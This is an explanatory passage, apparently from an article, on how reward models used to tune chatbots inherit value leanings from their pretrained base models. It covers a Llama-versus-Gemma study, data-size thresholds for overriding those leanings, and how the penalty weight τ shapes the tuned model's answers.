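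People's answers to a poll may also differ from what they want a chatbot to say. Someone who opposes abortion may still want a chatbot to stay neutral about it, so a reward model can serve people well without matching their opinions. An audit of a finished model also can't show where its leanings came from. The seven reward models could have learned from similar labels (three came from the same project, OpenAssistant), or the language models they were built on could have had similar leanings.

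### What the base model already favored

Separating these explanations requires training reward models on the same labels but from different pretrained models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

The idea came from an odd result in earlier work by Christian and others, who used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

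Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 variations of such questions. They used a published list of words that psychologists associate with personal achievement ("agency") or with relationships ("communion"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the *worst* thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern in the words they were most likely to produce.

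The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. When the researchers varied the amount of data, bringing the models close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice between two comparison datasets made little difference.

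By that standard, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with around 10,000 comparisons each, are too small to override the base model's leanings, while Anthropic's 2022 data, with about 160,000, might have been enough. But the threshold is very rough. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000, but that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. The threshold could also be too high, because Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might have erased more of the base model's leanings.

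The leanings likely last in part because few labels contradict them. If few comparisons depend on whether love matters more than freedom, the reward model can fit the data without changing how it initially ranked the two. The same problem arises with the religious labeler who sees two secular answers. A smaller number of comparisons chosen to test the value in question might shift the leanings more than another 100,000 ordinary ones, although Christian and colleagues didn't try this.

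The study shows that identical labels, combined in the same way, can produce reward models with different values. But it used one-word answers, which are very different from normal chatbot use, and it doesn't show that people would notice the difference in a conversation about, say, changing jobs.

The base model also influences the chatbot itself, because tuning starts from the base model and penalizes moving away from it. Suppose the base model gives an answer about independence four times as often as one about family, and the reward model scores the family answer higher by 1, which corresponds to a prediction that 73% of people would prefer it. With a penalty weight τ of 1, the ideal tuned model would still give the family answer only 40% of the time. With a τ of 0.5, it would give that answer 65% of the time, and with a τ of 0.1, almost always.
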